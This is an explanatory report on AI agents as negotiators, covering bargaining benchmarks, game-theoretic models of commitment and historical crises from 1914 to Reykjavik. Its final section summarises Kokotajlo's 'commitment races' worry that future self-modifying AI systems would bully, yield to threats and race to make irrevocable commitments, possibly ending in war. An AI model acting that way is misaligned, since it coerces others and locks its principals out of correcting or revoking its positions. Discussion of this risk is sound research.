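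Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people and models with a program built for the task. Their game has three players, who each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Chips of the other colours are worth between 10 cents and a dollar, and each player knows only their own values. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, every blue chip that goes from the first to the second creates 70 cents of joint gain. The players make nine offers in all, without conversation.

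The purpose-built program, which Qian and colleagues call a Bayesian agent, starts with all the values the other players might have. Each time someone accepts or refuses an offer, it discards the values that don't fit that response, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these programs achieved between 74% and 80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. The 216 human participants and groups of GPT-4o agents both achieved between 54% and 69%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved at most 45%.

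People and GPT-4o got similar totals with different strategies. People mostly offered about one chip for one chip, which looks fair. GPT-4o often offered several chips for one, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies of GPT-4o accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so nobody knows how GPT-4o would have done against a Bayesian agent. But they warn that a tougher opponent could exploit such a generous negotiator. They suggest combining a language model with a statistical tool like the Bayesian agent. In their game the tool had the exact rules and the range of possible values, but a foreign ministry would have to guess at both.

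### Easy deals and missed gains

Other experiments put models on both sides of a negotiation, and in nearly all of them reaching a deal is the easy part. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers negotiate over goods, food deliveries, taxi rides and flats. Each contract has a price and several other terms, such as the length of a lease. The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open ones, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B.

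At most 8% of any model's negotiations ran out of time, but the average deal captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5% of the Pareto frontier most often, in 21% of its deals, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. For every model, less than 9% of deals were both near the frontier and reasonably fair, with neither side getting more than about 72% of the gain.

Someone who knew both sides' preferences could easily find the best contract by choosing the option with the highest combined value for each term, then using the price to share out the gain. So the models lacked either knowledge of each other's preferences or the ability to use what they had learned. They were also instructed to keep their own preferences confidential, so some of the loss may be due to secrecy and would persist even with better models.

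*Mind or Message?* (2026) reports an even lower rate of efficient deals. Its 160 pairs of agents agreed 96% of the time, but fewer than 1% of the agreements were on the frontier, and the average deal lost about a fifth of the available value. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, but the agents settled on it only about a quarter of the time, no better than the paper's baseline. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but these agents look worse at noticing shared preferences than the people in Thompson and Hrebec's review, who missed them in about one in five agreements.

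The most favourable result comes from a simulated supply chain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 and a buyer resells it for 60, and they bargain over the number of units and the total price. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, with the strongest model from each company capturing 98.9% on average.

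The agents were slow, however, taking about three rounds where theoretically ideal bargainers would take 1.25. Each agent's instructions specified how much less a deal would be worth to it with every extra round, and when Liang and Xu include this loss, the captured gain falls to 66%. A round between two AI agents takes only seconds, so extra rounds matter less for a delegate that can exchange offers freely than for one that must wait for a minister's approval after each offer.

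The weakest model from each company sometimes made the more alarming mistake of accepting a contract that lost it money, despite instructions to refuse any such contract. One side did this in 19% of negotiations between these older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) and in none of those between the strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max).

### Why the results conflict

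GPT-5 gets 96% of the possible gain in one experiment, while GPT-5.4, a later model, reaches the frontier in only 14.5% of its deals in another. The results differ partly because they measure different things. The table below scores four deals over the river and the bay in three ways. The last column uses the formula from AgenticPay, which gives 20 points for any acceptable deal reached at once and up to 80 more for a large and evenly shared gain.

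| Deal | Share of possible joint gain | On the Pareto frontier? | AgenticPay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the river, B takes the bay | 100% | Yes | 100 |
| Each takes nine-tenths of the issue it values more and a tenth of the other | 92% | No | 88 |
| A takes the river and half the bay | 80% | Yes | 51 |
| Split the river and the bay evenly | 60% | No | 49 |

A delegate that always reached the second deal would outscore the students on the first measure but never reach the frontier, while one that always forced the third deal on its opponent would always reach the frontier but have a poor AgenticPay score. For most governments, the share of the gain is the more useful number, because being slightly off the frontier does little harm.

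Scoring doesn't explain everything, since the average AgenticPay deal also captured no more than two-thirds of the possible gain. Those tasks were harder in several ways. The models had to judge products from photographs, and each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which may have left too little room to work through the possible packages. Another difficulty was that 120 of the 160 tasks had several buyers or sellers, and a well-designed contract with the wrong partner counted as a loss. This seems to have had only a small effect, because GPT-5.4 scored 36.8 in the two-party tasks and 35.2 in the rest. The 13 models in the business-school exercises, by contrast, had all passed a screening test that included the same job-offer exercise.

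The supply-chain task was easier than either. The agents knew the formulas for both sides' profits, and the only secret was which of two levels of demand the buyer faced. A deal was always worthwhile, because the product sold for twice what it cost to make. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to cases like this, so the agents could in principle have captured all the available gains. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) similarly found that in its simplest settings, where nothing depends on chance, several pairs of models negotiated contracts on or close to the exact frontier.

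Some of the most pessimistic findings come from old or small models. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay as much as $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, and as sellers they often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. When one side was given a better alternative or more time, the models mostly failed to take advantage of it. Shah and colleagues tested only small models, but conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. In the business-school exercises, GPT-4.1 did its sums correctly 5% of the time and GPT-5 more than 99% of the time.

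The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger ones since. The stronger models are unlikely to have much trouble with arithmetic or keeping track of offers. It is harder to say whether they would be better at discovering what an opponent is hiding, since a stronger opponent would also be better at hiding it.

### When one side has the better model

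Most of these experiments gave the agents made-up preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell actual belongings for them. Claude briefly interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and each person received a $100 budget. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterward to hand over the goods.

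Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the trades. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

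The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have paid little attention because the sums were small. A ministry would examine a treaty much more closely than these employees examined these small sales.

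But a close reading of the treaty might not reveal the problem. Suppose state B has the weaker delegate and gets the deal in which A takes the river and half the bay. B's 35 points are better than no deal, and because the treaty is on the Pareto frontier, no reviewer could find a change that helps B without making A worse off. B's government would see the loss only by comparing the treaty with others that a better delegate might have won, such as the swap worth 70 points. Anthropic's researchers could make that comparison because they ran the same market four times. A government could rehearse the talks with several models, but it would have to guess what the other side was willing to accept.

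Buying the strongest model would not necessarily solve this. Liang and Xu found that a stronger model got a larger share than a weaker one from the same company, but this did not hold between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was good at creating joint gains, but kept only 27% of them when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A government that chose its delegate by general ability could therefore pick one that habitually gives away too much in the role it has to play.

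Instructions may also matter. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after controlling for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. In the supply-chain study, by contrast, the patience levels set in the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. Both agents knew these levels and had no reason to doubt them, but if a state announced that its delegate was in no hurry, the other side would wonder whether that was true.

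Given these risks, states might prefer to keep AI as an adviser, as many people seem to. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which Yang and Nyarko summarise, more than 200 people could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. They preferred the adviser, which left them in control, although they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

### From scored tasks to a treaty

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closer to diplomacy than the other experiments with delegates. Six simulated countries negotiate once a year over tariffs and how much of each product they will buy from one another. Software turns the signed terms into policy and simulates trade for five years, and each country gets a score based on its growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supply of important goods. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

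The basic agent reached agreement 75% of the time and averaged a score of 57, compared with 15% and 38 for an agent that acted at random. Some of the basic agent's deals achieved nothing because they consisted of friendly statements about market access, with no terms that the software could carry out. In others, an exporter promised more than it could produce. With much more elaborate scaffolding, the same model scored 69. When that agent could also remember how its past deals had turned out, its score rose from 58 to 73 over 20 repeated games, though real states rarely get to negotiate the same treaty that many times.

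Unlike two-party tasks, the simulation also includes the effects of a deal on third countries. If one country promises another 30% of its market for a product, the other suppliers must share the rest. A bilateral treaty can thus be a Pareto improvement for its two signatories but leave a third state worse off. Kong and colleagues say that their simulation is not a model of real diplomacy, and they designed both the game and the agent that did best in it.

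Even in simple markets, AI negotiators do worse when more parties are involved. The average AgenticPay score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 with more buyers or sellers, and it fell most for the two open models. Climate negotiators, by comparison, have to satisfy nearly 200 governments.

Governments also often lack a settled view of what they want, and even individuals find it hard to convey their wishes to an agent. In Project Deal, where the interviews took less than ten minutes, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

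*Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* (Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, 2026) describes a climate simulation that avoids this difficulty by having the researchers decide. They divided the world into six blocs, one combining China and Russia, and used AI agents to represent them. The agents' preferences were drawn from public statements and economic data under the researchers' supervision. Negotiation software invented by Thiessen then searched for a package of emissions cuts, payments and penalties, and found one that was better for all six blocs than an initial agreement. The total gain was about 30%, or nearly a trillion dollars a year.

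The researchers had deliberately hurried the initial agreement, which left plenty of room for improvement. Thiessen and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce how diplomats behave. Their result shows that software can find a good package once someone has written down what every bloc wants. Real governments would have to say what they want themselves, and they would have the usual reasons to exaggerate.

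The package also depended on which issues the researchers had put on the list. When they removed a global climate fund, the software found no package that the other blocs would accept and that left the poorer countries of the Global South better off. It could not have suggested such a fund itself, because it searched only among the options it had. A language model can suggest new terms, as GPT-4.1 did for the sale of the web domain. But that experiment had no scores, and it would have been hard to assign points in advance to terms nobody had thought of.

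## How commitments and threats work between states

In most of the experiments above, either side could change its position until it accepted a deal. Real negotiators sometimes give up that freedom on purpose. A leader might vow in public never to concede an island, or a parliament might forbid its ministers to sign a deal below a certain figure. The other side then has to decide whether to believe the position is final.

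### How binding yourself can make you stronger

The standard account of this tactic comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls thinking of the idea in graduate school and then seeing it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan. According to the historian Philippe Fontaine, the question of how to demonstrate America's commitment to the "free world" dominated policy discussions when Schelling wrote up the idea in the mid-1950s.

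Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks how a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can convince the seller that he will pay only $16,000. Saying so won't work if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet works because the seller can see it and the buyer can't cancel it. If the seller could find the third person and pay a small sum for the buyer's release, the bargaining would start again with three people.

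An agent with rigid instructions can serve the same purpose. Schelling's example is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent gets a good price because he cannot pay more. American negotiators can likewise hold a position more firmly when the law fixes it and Congress will not meet in time to change the law. An agent may also have different incentives from its principal. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) cites a 2001 experiment in which sending a delegate helped the sender, as long as the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

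A government could bind an AI delegate to fixed terms more firmly than it can bind an ambassador. It could set the terms, show them to the other side, and give up its own ability to change them until the talks end. An ambassador with strict instructions can usually call home for new ones when the talks are about to fail, and the other side knows this. But calling home also helps when the instructions turn out to be wrong.

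Schelling also illustrates this danger, with an imagined culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people there bargain over a sale face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter and a promise binds from the moment of signing, both may sign incompatible promises before either letter arrives, and then no sale is possible. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because nobody can deter him by committing first. AI delegates would exchange messages much faster than the post, but the same accident could happen whenever a delegate can commit without first reading the other side's latest message.

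Schelling also discusses threats like the blockade in the river example, which work only if the threatener binds itself in advance. If such a threat succeeds, the threatener does not have to carry it out. One defence he describes is a narrow agenda. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, a threat to raise some other tariff has little effect on negotiators who have no authority to discuss other goods. A delegate that could discuss only the river and the bay would be similarly hard to threaten with a blockade, though state A could still threaten B's government directly.

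Schelling also suggests helping an opponent escape its own commitment. A negotiator can argue that the other side's pledge, properly understood, allows the concession, so that the other side can give way without seeming to have bluffed. A vague pledge, such as a speech about national honour, is easy to reinterpret in this way, but an instruction to reject anything below 85 points leaves almost no room for it.

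### Too much commitment and too little

Wars are costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from reaching one.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 points. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost A 5 points and B 10. War is then worth 55 points to A and 30 to B. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave A between 55 and 70 points. Fearon gives three reasons why they might fight anyway.

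One is private information combined with reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 points or 30, and thinks the two equally likely. If A claims 70 points, B will accept in either case. If A claims 90, B will accept only if its costs are high, and will otherwise fight. The larger claim gives A an average of 72.5 points, so A makes it and knowingly accepts an even chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so whether or not it was true. It has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Fearon points out that such signals can themselves increase the risk of war.

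Another explanation is the commitment problem. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises to 70% if it attacks first and falls to 50% if B does. A now needs at least 65 points to keep the peace and B needs at least 40, which adds up to 105 when there are only 100 to divide. Both would still prefer many compromises to a war, but neither could trust the other to keep to one. A similar problem arises when one state is growing stronger, because it can't make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. Fearon stresses that its declining rival may attack now because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

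Fearon's third explanation is that some things cannot be divided, such as the right to choose who sits on a throne. He finds this less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

A state with a commitment problem cannot bind itself when it needs to, while one that commits prematurely binds itself too early. A delegate whose promises nobody could revoke, as in the river example, would ease commitment problems but make premature commitments more likely. The two problems can also occur together, since a state that cannot prove its resolve by talking has a reason to bind itself.

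### Dividing 100 points

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often such demands would collide. Two states, A and B, must divide 100 points. Each either stays flexible or commits to a demand of *d* points, where *d* is more than 50 and less than 100. They choose at the same time. Two flexible states split the points evenly, and a flexible state accepts a committed state's demand. If both commit, they reach no deal and get nothing. The table shows the payoffs for a demand of 60, with A's points first.

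| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A commits to 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A gains 10 points by committing if B stays flexible, but loses 40 if B commits too. Game theorists call this kind of game "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

The game has two equilibria in which one state commits and the other gives way. Neither involves conflict, but each state prefers the one in which it gets 60 points. Two similar states with no custom to guide them may be unable to settle which of them gives way.

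There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each state commits with the same probability *p*. A state will randomize only if both options give it the same expected payoff. Committing gives *d* only if the other state stays flexible, so its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*d*. Staying flexible has an expected payoff of 50(1 − *p*) + (100 − *d*)*p*. Setting these equal gives *p* = (*d* − 50)/50.

With a demand of 60, each state commits with probability 0.2. Both commit, which leads to conflict, 4% of the time, and each expects 48 points, slightly less than the 50 it would get if both stayed flexible. With a demand of 80, each commits with probability 0.6, conflict occurs 36% of the time, and each expects only 32 points. States commit more often when the demand is larger because they gain more if the other state stays flexible, but both end up worse off.

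In this equilibrium, making failure less painful leaves both states slightly worse off. Suppose each state got 20 points, rather than nothing, when their commitments collided. With a demand of 60, each would then commit a third of the time. The chance of conflict would rise from 4% to 11%, and each state's expected payoff would fall from 48 points to about 47. The smaller penalty makes each state more willing to risk committing, and the harm from more frequent conflict outweighs the benefit of making each conflict less damaging.

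The danger in the model arises because each state chooses without seeing the other's choice. If B could see A's commitment before choosing, B would give way and the states would reach a deal worth 60 to A and 40 to B. This would avoid conflict but reward whichever state commits first. That reward is the starting point for the argument that AI delegates would race to commit.

### When a commitment may not hold

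In practice, attempts to commit often fail, because a parliament can repeal its law and a leader can explain away a vow. Suppose each attempt succeeds only with probability *q*, and a state whose attempt fails remains flexible.

Attempting to commit is worthwhile whenever the other side is unlikely enough to end up committed, and the cut-off is the same (*d* − 50)/50 as before. If *q* is below the cut-off, attempting is the better choice whatever the other side does, because even a rival that always tries will usually fail. So both states try, and their demands collide with probability *q*². For a demand of 80, the cut-off is 0.6:

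| Chance that an attempt holds | Chance of conflict | Each state expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 42 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 32 |
| 0.9, neither side defers | 36% | 32 |
| 0.9, B leaves committing to A | 0% | 77 for A, 23 for B |

More reliable commitments therefore increase conflict at first. Above the cut-off, the states can also settle into an arrangement where only one tries to commit, because an attempt by the other would be too likely to end in conflict. Conflict may then disappear, though the result is very unequal. If neither state is willing to give way, both try to commit less often as commitments become more reliable, and the rate of conflict stays at 36%.

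Vincent Crawford reached a related result in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the first formal model of Schelling's argument. In Crawford's model, each side chooses its own demand and only later discovers how much it would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises the finding: there are usually equilibria without disagreement when backing down is likely to bring a large loss, but every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when a large loss is unlikely enough. Weak commitments can therefore lead to disagreement because each side thinks it can safely try one.

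The size of the demands also matters. Dutta works through a version of Crawford's model in which each side can either back down without penalty or not back down at all, and knows only which of these applies to itself. In one equilibrium, if each side has a 40% chance of becoming unable to back down, both demand 70 points and they fail to agree 16% of the time. They cannot demand more than 70 without changing how the game works, because a side that could back down would then do better by pretending that it couldn't.

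The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen are more pessimistic. In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), they assume that commitments are irrevocable and that making one slightly lowers a side's payoff. The only symmetric equilibrium then has a high probability of disagreement, and in the two others one side takes everything. In a 2008 article, they allowed for attempts that might fail and found that the chance of conflict was *q*² however reliable the attempts were. A state that is going to risk a collision anyway may as well demand everything, and the table above matches their result if the demand is 100 rather than 80, because the cut-off then rises to 1.

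Dutta doubts this last step. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, chance alone decides whether a side has to back down, so an extreme demand is no more likely to meet resistance than a moderate one. In reality, a state that would get almost nothing by conceding has little reason to concede. A greedier demand therefore strengthens the opponent's commitment, so both sides have a reason to ask for less. When Dutta adds this effect and assumes that both sides face the same uncertain cost of backing down and learn it almost exactly before deciding, disagreement disappears. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the idea to talks with many rounds. If the sides know each other well enough to drop any plan that both would want to renegotiate, they agree at once. In some other equilibria, they begin with extreme demands and soften them over time.

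How long a commitment lasts seems to matter as much as how firm it is. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies commitments that expire after each round, as when governments give their delegates new limits before every session. In its model, the two sides reach a deal immediately. The model assumes that they take turns making offers and know what each other wants, so it leaves out the secrecy that makes real talks difficult. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) considers commitments that last for an unpredictable time. These lead to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping that the other's commitment will lapse first. A government worried about premature commitment might therefore do better to make its delegate's instructions expire after each session than to make them less strict.

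Treaties with many parties are harder to agree on. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, if everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains from a deal. Equilibria that waste nothing also exist, but only when commitments are likely enough to hold and there are few enough parties. Under majority voting, every equilibrium is efficient because no party can block a deal alone. This result doesn't apply to climate talks, where governments decide by consensus.

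People given the power to commit have made more moderate demands than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of strangers divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum, theory predicted that the responder would demand 10 euros, but most asked for about half the money. When both people could commit, they chose positions even closer to an equal split. In the later rounds of both versions, pairs lost almost none of the money, whereas pairs without the power to commit still failed to agree fairly often.

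Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. An equal split of 12 euros is also an obvious meeting point, but two governments may have quite different ideas about how to divide a river fairly, and each may commit sincerely to its own. An AI delegate that shared people's sense of fairness might show similar restraint, but a government hoping for an advantage might instruct it not to.

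### Ultimatums and timetables in July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War looks at first like the clearest example of commitments colliding. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary obtained Germany's support and, on 23 July 1914, gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands. Serbia accepted most of them but refused to let Austrian officials take part in a judicial inquiry on its territory. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop, then declared war on Russia on 1 August. Germany's war plan began with an attack on France through Belgium, and by 4 August Britain was at war too.

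The ultimatum to Serbia is a poor example of a premature commitment, because the Austrian ministers who wrote it expected a refusal and mostly wanted one. They and the Germans misjudged who else would fight, and Fearon uses the crisis to show why diplomacy didn't correct this mistake. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not stand for military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia would have had reason to give them even if it were bluffing.

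Germany also concealed its position. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to support British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may therefore not have realised until about 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. That night Bethmann Hollweg pressed Austria-Hungary to accept talks, but Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia and Russia had begun to mobilise.

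Historians disagree about whether the mobilisation plans then forced the leaders into a wider war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that they did. Each army depended on thousands of trains running to a fixed schedule, and each general staff feared that a delay would leave its country exposed. On 1 August, when a misunderstood message suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that the army could not improvise such a change.

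In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Russian and German leaders understood that a general mobilisation would probably mean war, and he rejects the idea that they lost control. The tsar approved a general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the kaiser, and approved it again the next day. This suggests that he knew how serious the decision was and that he could still reverse it. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer go further and argue that Germany's leaders wanted the war.

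Fearon's position falls between these views. He finds no sign that European leaders thought striking first was so valuable that no agreement could hold. After all, they had lived at peace with the same weapons and plans before July. But he thinks the perceived advantage of attacking first left fewer settlements that both sides would accept, so a few costly signals were enough to commit them to war.

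That seems the most plausible reading, although Fischer's followers would say it gives Germany too much credit. It also separates two things an automated delegate might do. The German plan limited the kaiser's options before the crisis began, because it included no usable plan for a war against Russia alone. The tsar chose twice to mobilise, with a day in between to reconsider. If software had carried out both kinds of step automatically, he would not have had that day.

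### Khrushchev's Berlin deadline

On 27 November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin and make it a demilitarised "free city". If they did not, he said, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city, which ran through East German territory. The Western powers refused to give up their rights in Berlin, and the deadline passed on 27 May 1959 with no treaty.

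The threat closely matched one of Schelling's tactics. Handing the checkpoints to East Germany would have left a less cautious government in charge of them, so the West would have had to choose between dealing with it and fighting its way through. But Khrushchev only threatened to hand them over. Until he did so, he could postpone the decision without losing much, and by January 1959 Soviet officials were saying that the note was not an ultimatum. He also had a good reason not to give the checkpoints to the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, who pressed for more than Khrushchev wanted to risk, as Hope Harrison describes in *Driving the Soviets up the Wall* (2003).

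The West had made a firmer commitment in Berlin by stationing a little over 10,000 troops there. They could not have held the city against the Soviet army or retreated from it. Schelling had written two years earlier that a token force with no way to retreat makes a commitment to resist more credible. An attack on Berlin would have immediately killed American soldiers, which any president would have found hard to ignore.

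Khrushchev's loose commitment still brought him limited gains. The four powers' foreign ministers met in Geneva in May 1959 to discuss Germany, and Khrushchev visited the United States in September. He renewed the demand in 1961 with a deadline at the end of that year, then dropped it in October, two months after East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall. Because the commitment was loose, he was able to retreat twice. In the model, a failed attempt at commitment carries no penalty. Khrushchev probably lost some credibility, because American officials had less reason to take his second deadline seriously than his first.

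### Whether leaders pay for backing down

Khrushchev did not have to face voters after the deadline passed, which matters according to one influential theory. Schelling had observed that negotiators often make public statements to stir up opinion at home so that they can no longer concede. Fearon developed the idea in a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, where he used the term "audience cost" for the harm a leader suffers at home for escalating a dispute in public and then backing down. Because each public step makes retreat more harmful to the leader, only a government fairly willing to fight will take many of them. Fearon argued that democracies should find it easier than dictatorships to send believable signals, because their leaders are easier to punish.

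Surveys give the theory some support. In a 2007 experiment, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president in an imaginary crisis. They disapproved more strongly of a president who threatened to use force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start.

Historical studies have given the theory less support. The theory predicts that some governments will give way because they see that their opponent has publicly trapped itself. Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence of this. Governments judged each other's resolve mainly by the interests at stake and the balance of power, and leaders often tried to keep their options open.

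Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reached a similar conclusion in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011). They found that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, because they think doing so is unwise. When leaders do back down, the public cares more about whether the policy was sensible than whether it matched what the leader had said. Voters may also punish a leader for damaging the country's honour even if the leader never made an explicit threat. Dictators threatened by a democratic leader do not seem to reason about that leader's domestic troubles as the theory assumes.

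These findings are hard to reconcile with the surveys only if one expects audience costs to be both real and large. Survey respondents read about an unambiguous threat and give an immediate judgement, whereas actual presidents choose vaguer words and have months to explain what they meant. There is also a selection problem. If audience costs work well, leaders will avoid threats they may have to abandon, and historians will see few leaders punished for backing down.

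If Snyder and Borghard are right, human leaders already avoid premature commitment by being vague. A government could find it harder to stay vague when it has to turn its position into instructions for an AI delegate. A minister can say a port is "vital" without deciding whether to fight for it, but a delegate with power to make threats would need some guidance about when to make them.

### Missile defence at Reykjavik

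US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to a very large arms deal. Both accepted the idea of halving their long-range nuclear weapons within five years. They also largely agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. On the second afternoon they discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and even all nuclear weapons.

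The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, much of it in space. Gorbachev insisted that both countries confine their testing of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years, and he would not accept the weapons cuts separately. Reagan refused, telling Gorbachev that he had promised the American people not to give up the programme. The summit ended without an agreement.

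Each man had therefore brought a position that ruled out the other's. Reagan's was a public promise, and Gorbachev's was a package that the Soviet leadership had approved in advance. They may have lost far more by failing to agree than the disputed point was worth, because the defences were many years from being ready, and restricting research to the laboratory for a decade would probably not have delayed them much. If so, the result resembles the outcome in the model where both states commit and get nothing.

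There are two reasons for caution. First, Reagan may have valued missile defence that highly, in which case his promise only described preferences he already had. Schelling warned that an outsider can seldom tell a deliberate tactic from a sincere one. Second, the larger deal might not have survived. The idea of abolishing ballistic missiles alarmed senior American officers and several European governments, since NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. A treaty would also have needed the Senate's approval.

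In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles from the rest of his arms-control package. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, and in 1991 they signed another that made large cuts in long-range weapons. Gorbachev could separate the issues because his insistence on a single package was a policy he could persuade his colleagues to change. A delegate with irrevocable instructions to accept the whole package or nothing would have had to keep refusing a separate deal.

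## The argument that AI delegates would race to commit

Khrushchev and Gorbachev could both retreat from their positions. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems could commit to positions that nobody can change, and would rush to do so first.

Daniel Kokotajlo set out this worry in *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay on an online forum. The essay is about future AI systems that can rewrite their own code, and it doesn't discuss diplomacy. The systems he has in mind choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, even if someone arranged those options to exploit them. Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They also give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them, even if the other side made the threat only because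 it expected them to give in.

When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can get a lot from the other. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much about the other or thought much about what to demand. An agent counts as first if it has already committed when it learns of the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. If both commit in ignorance of each other, their demands may be incompatible. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

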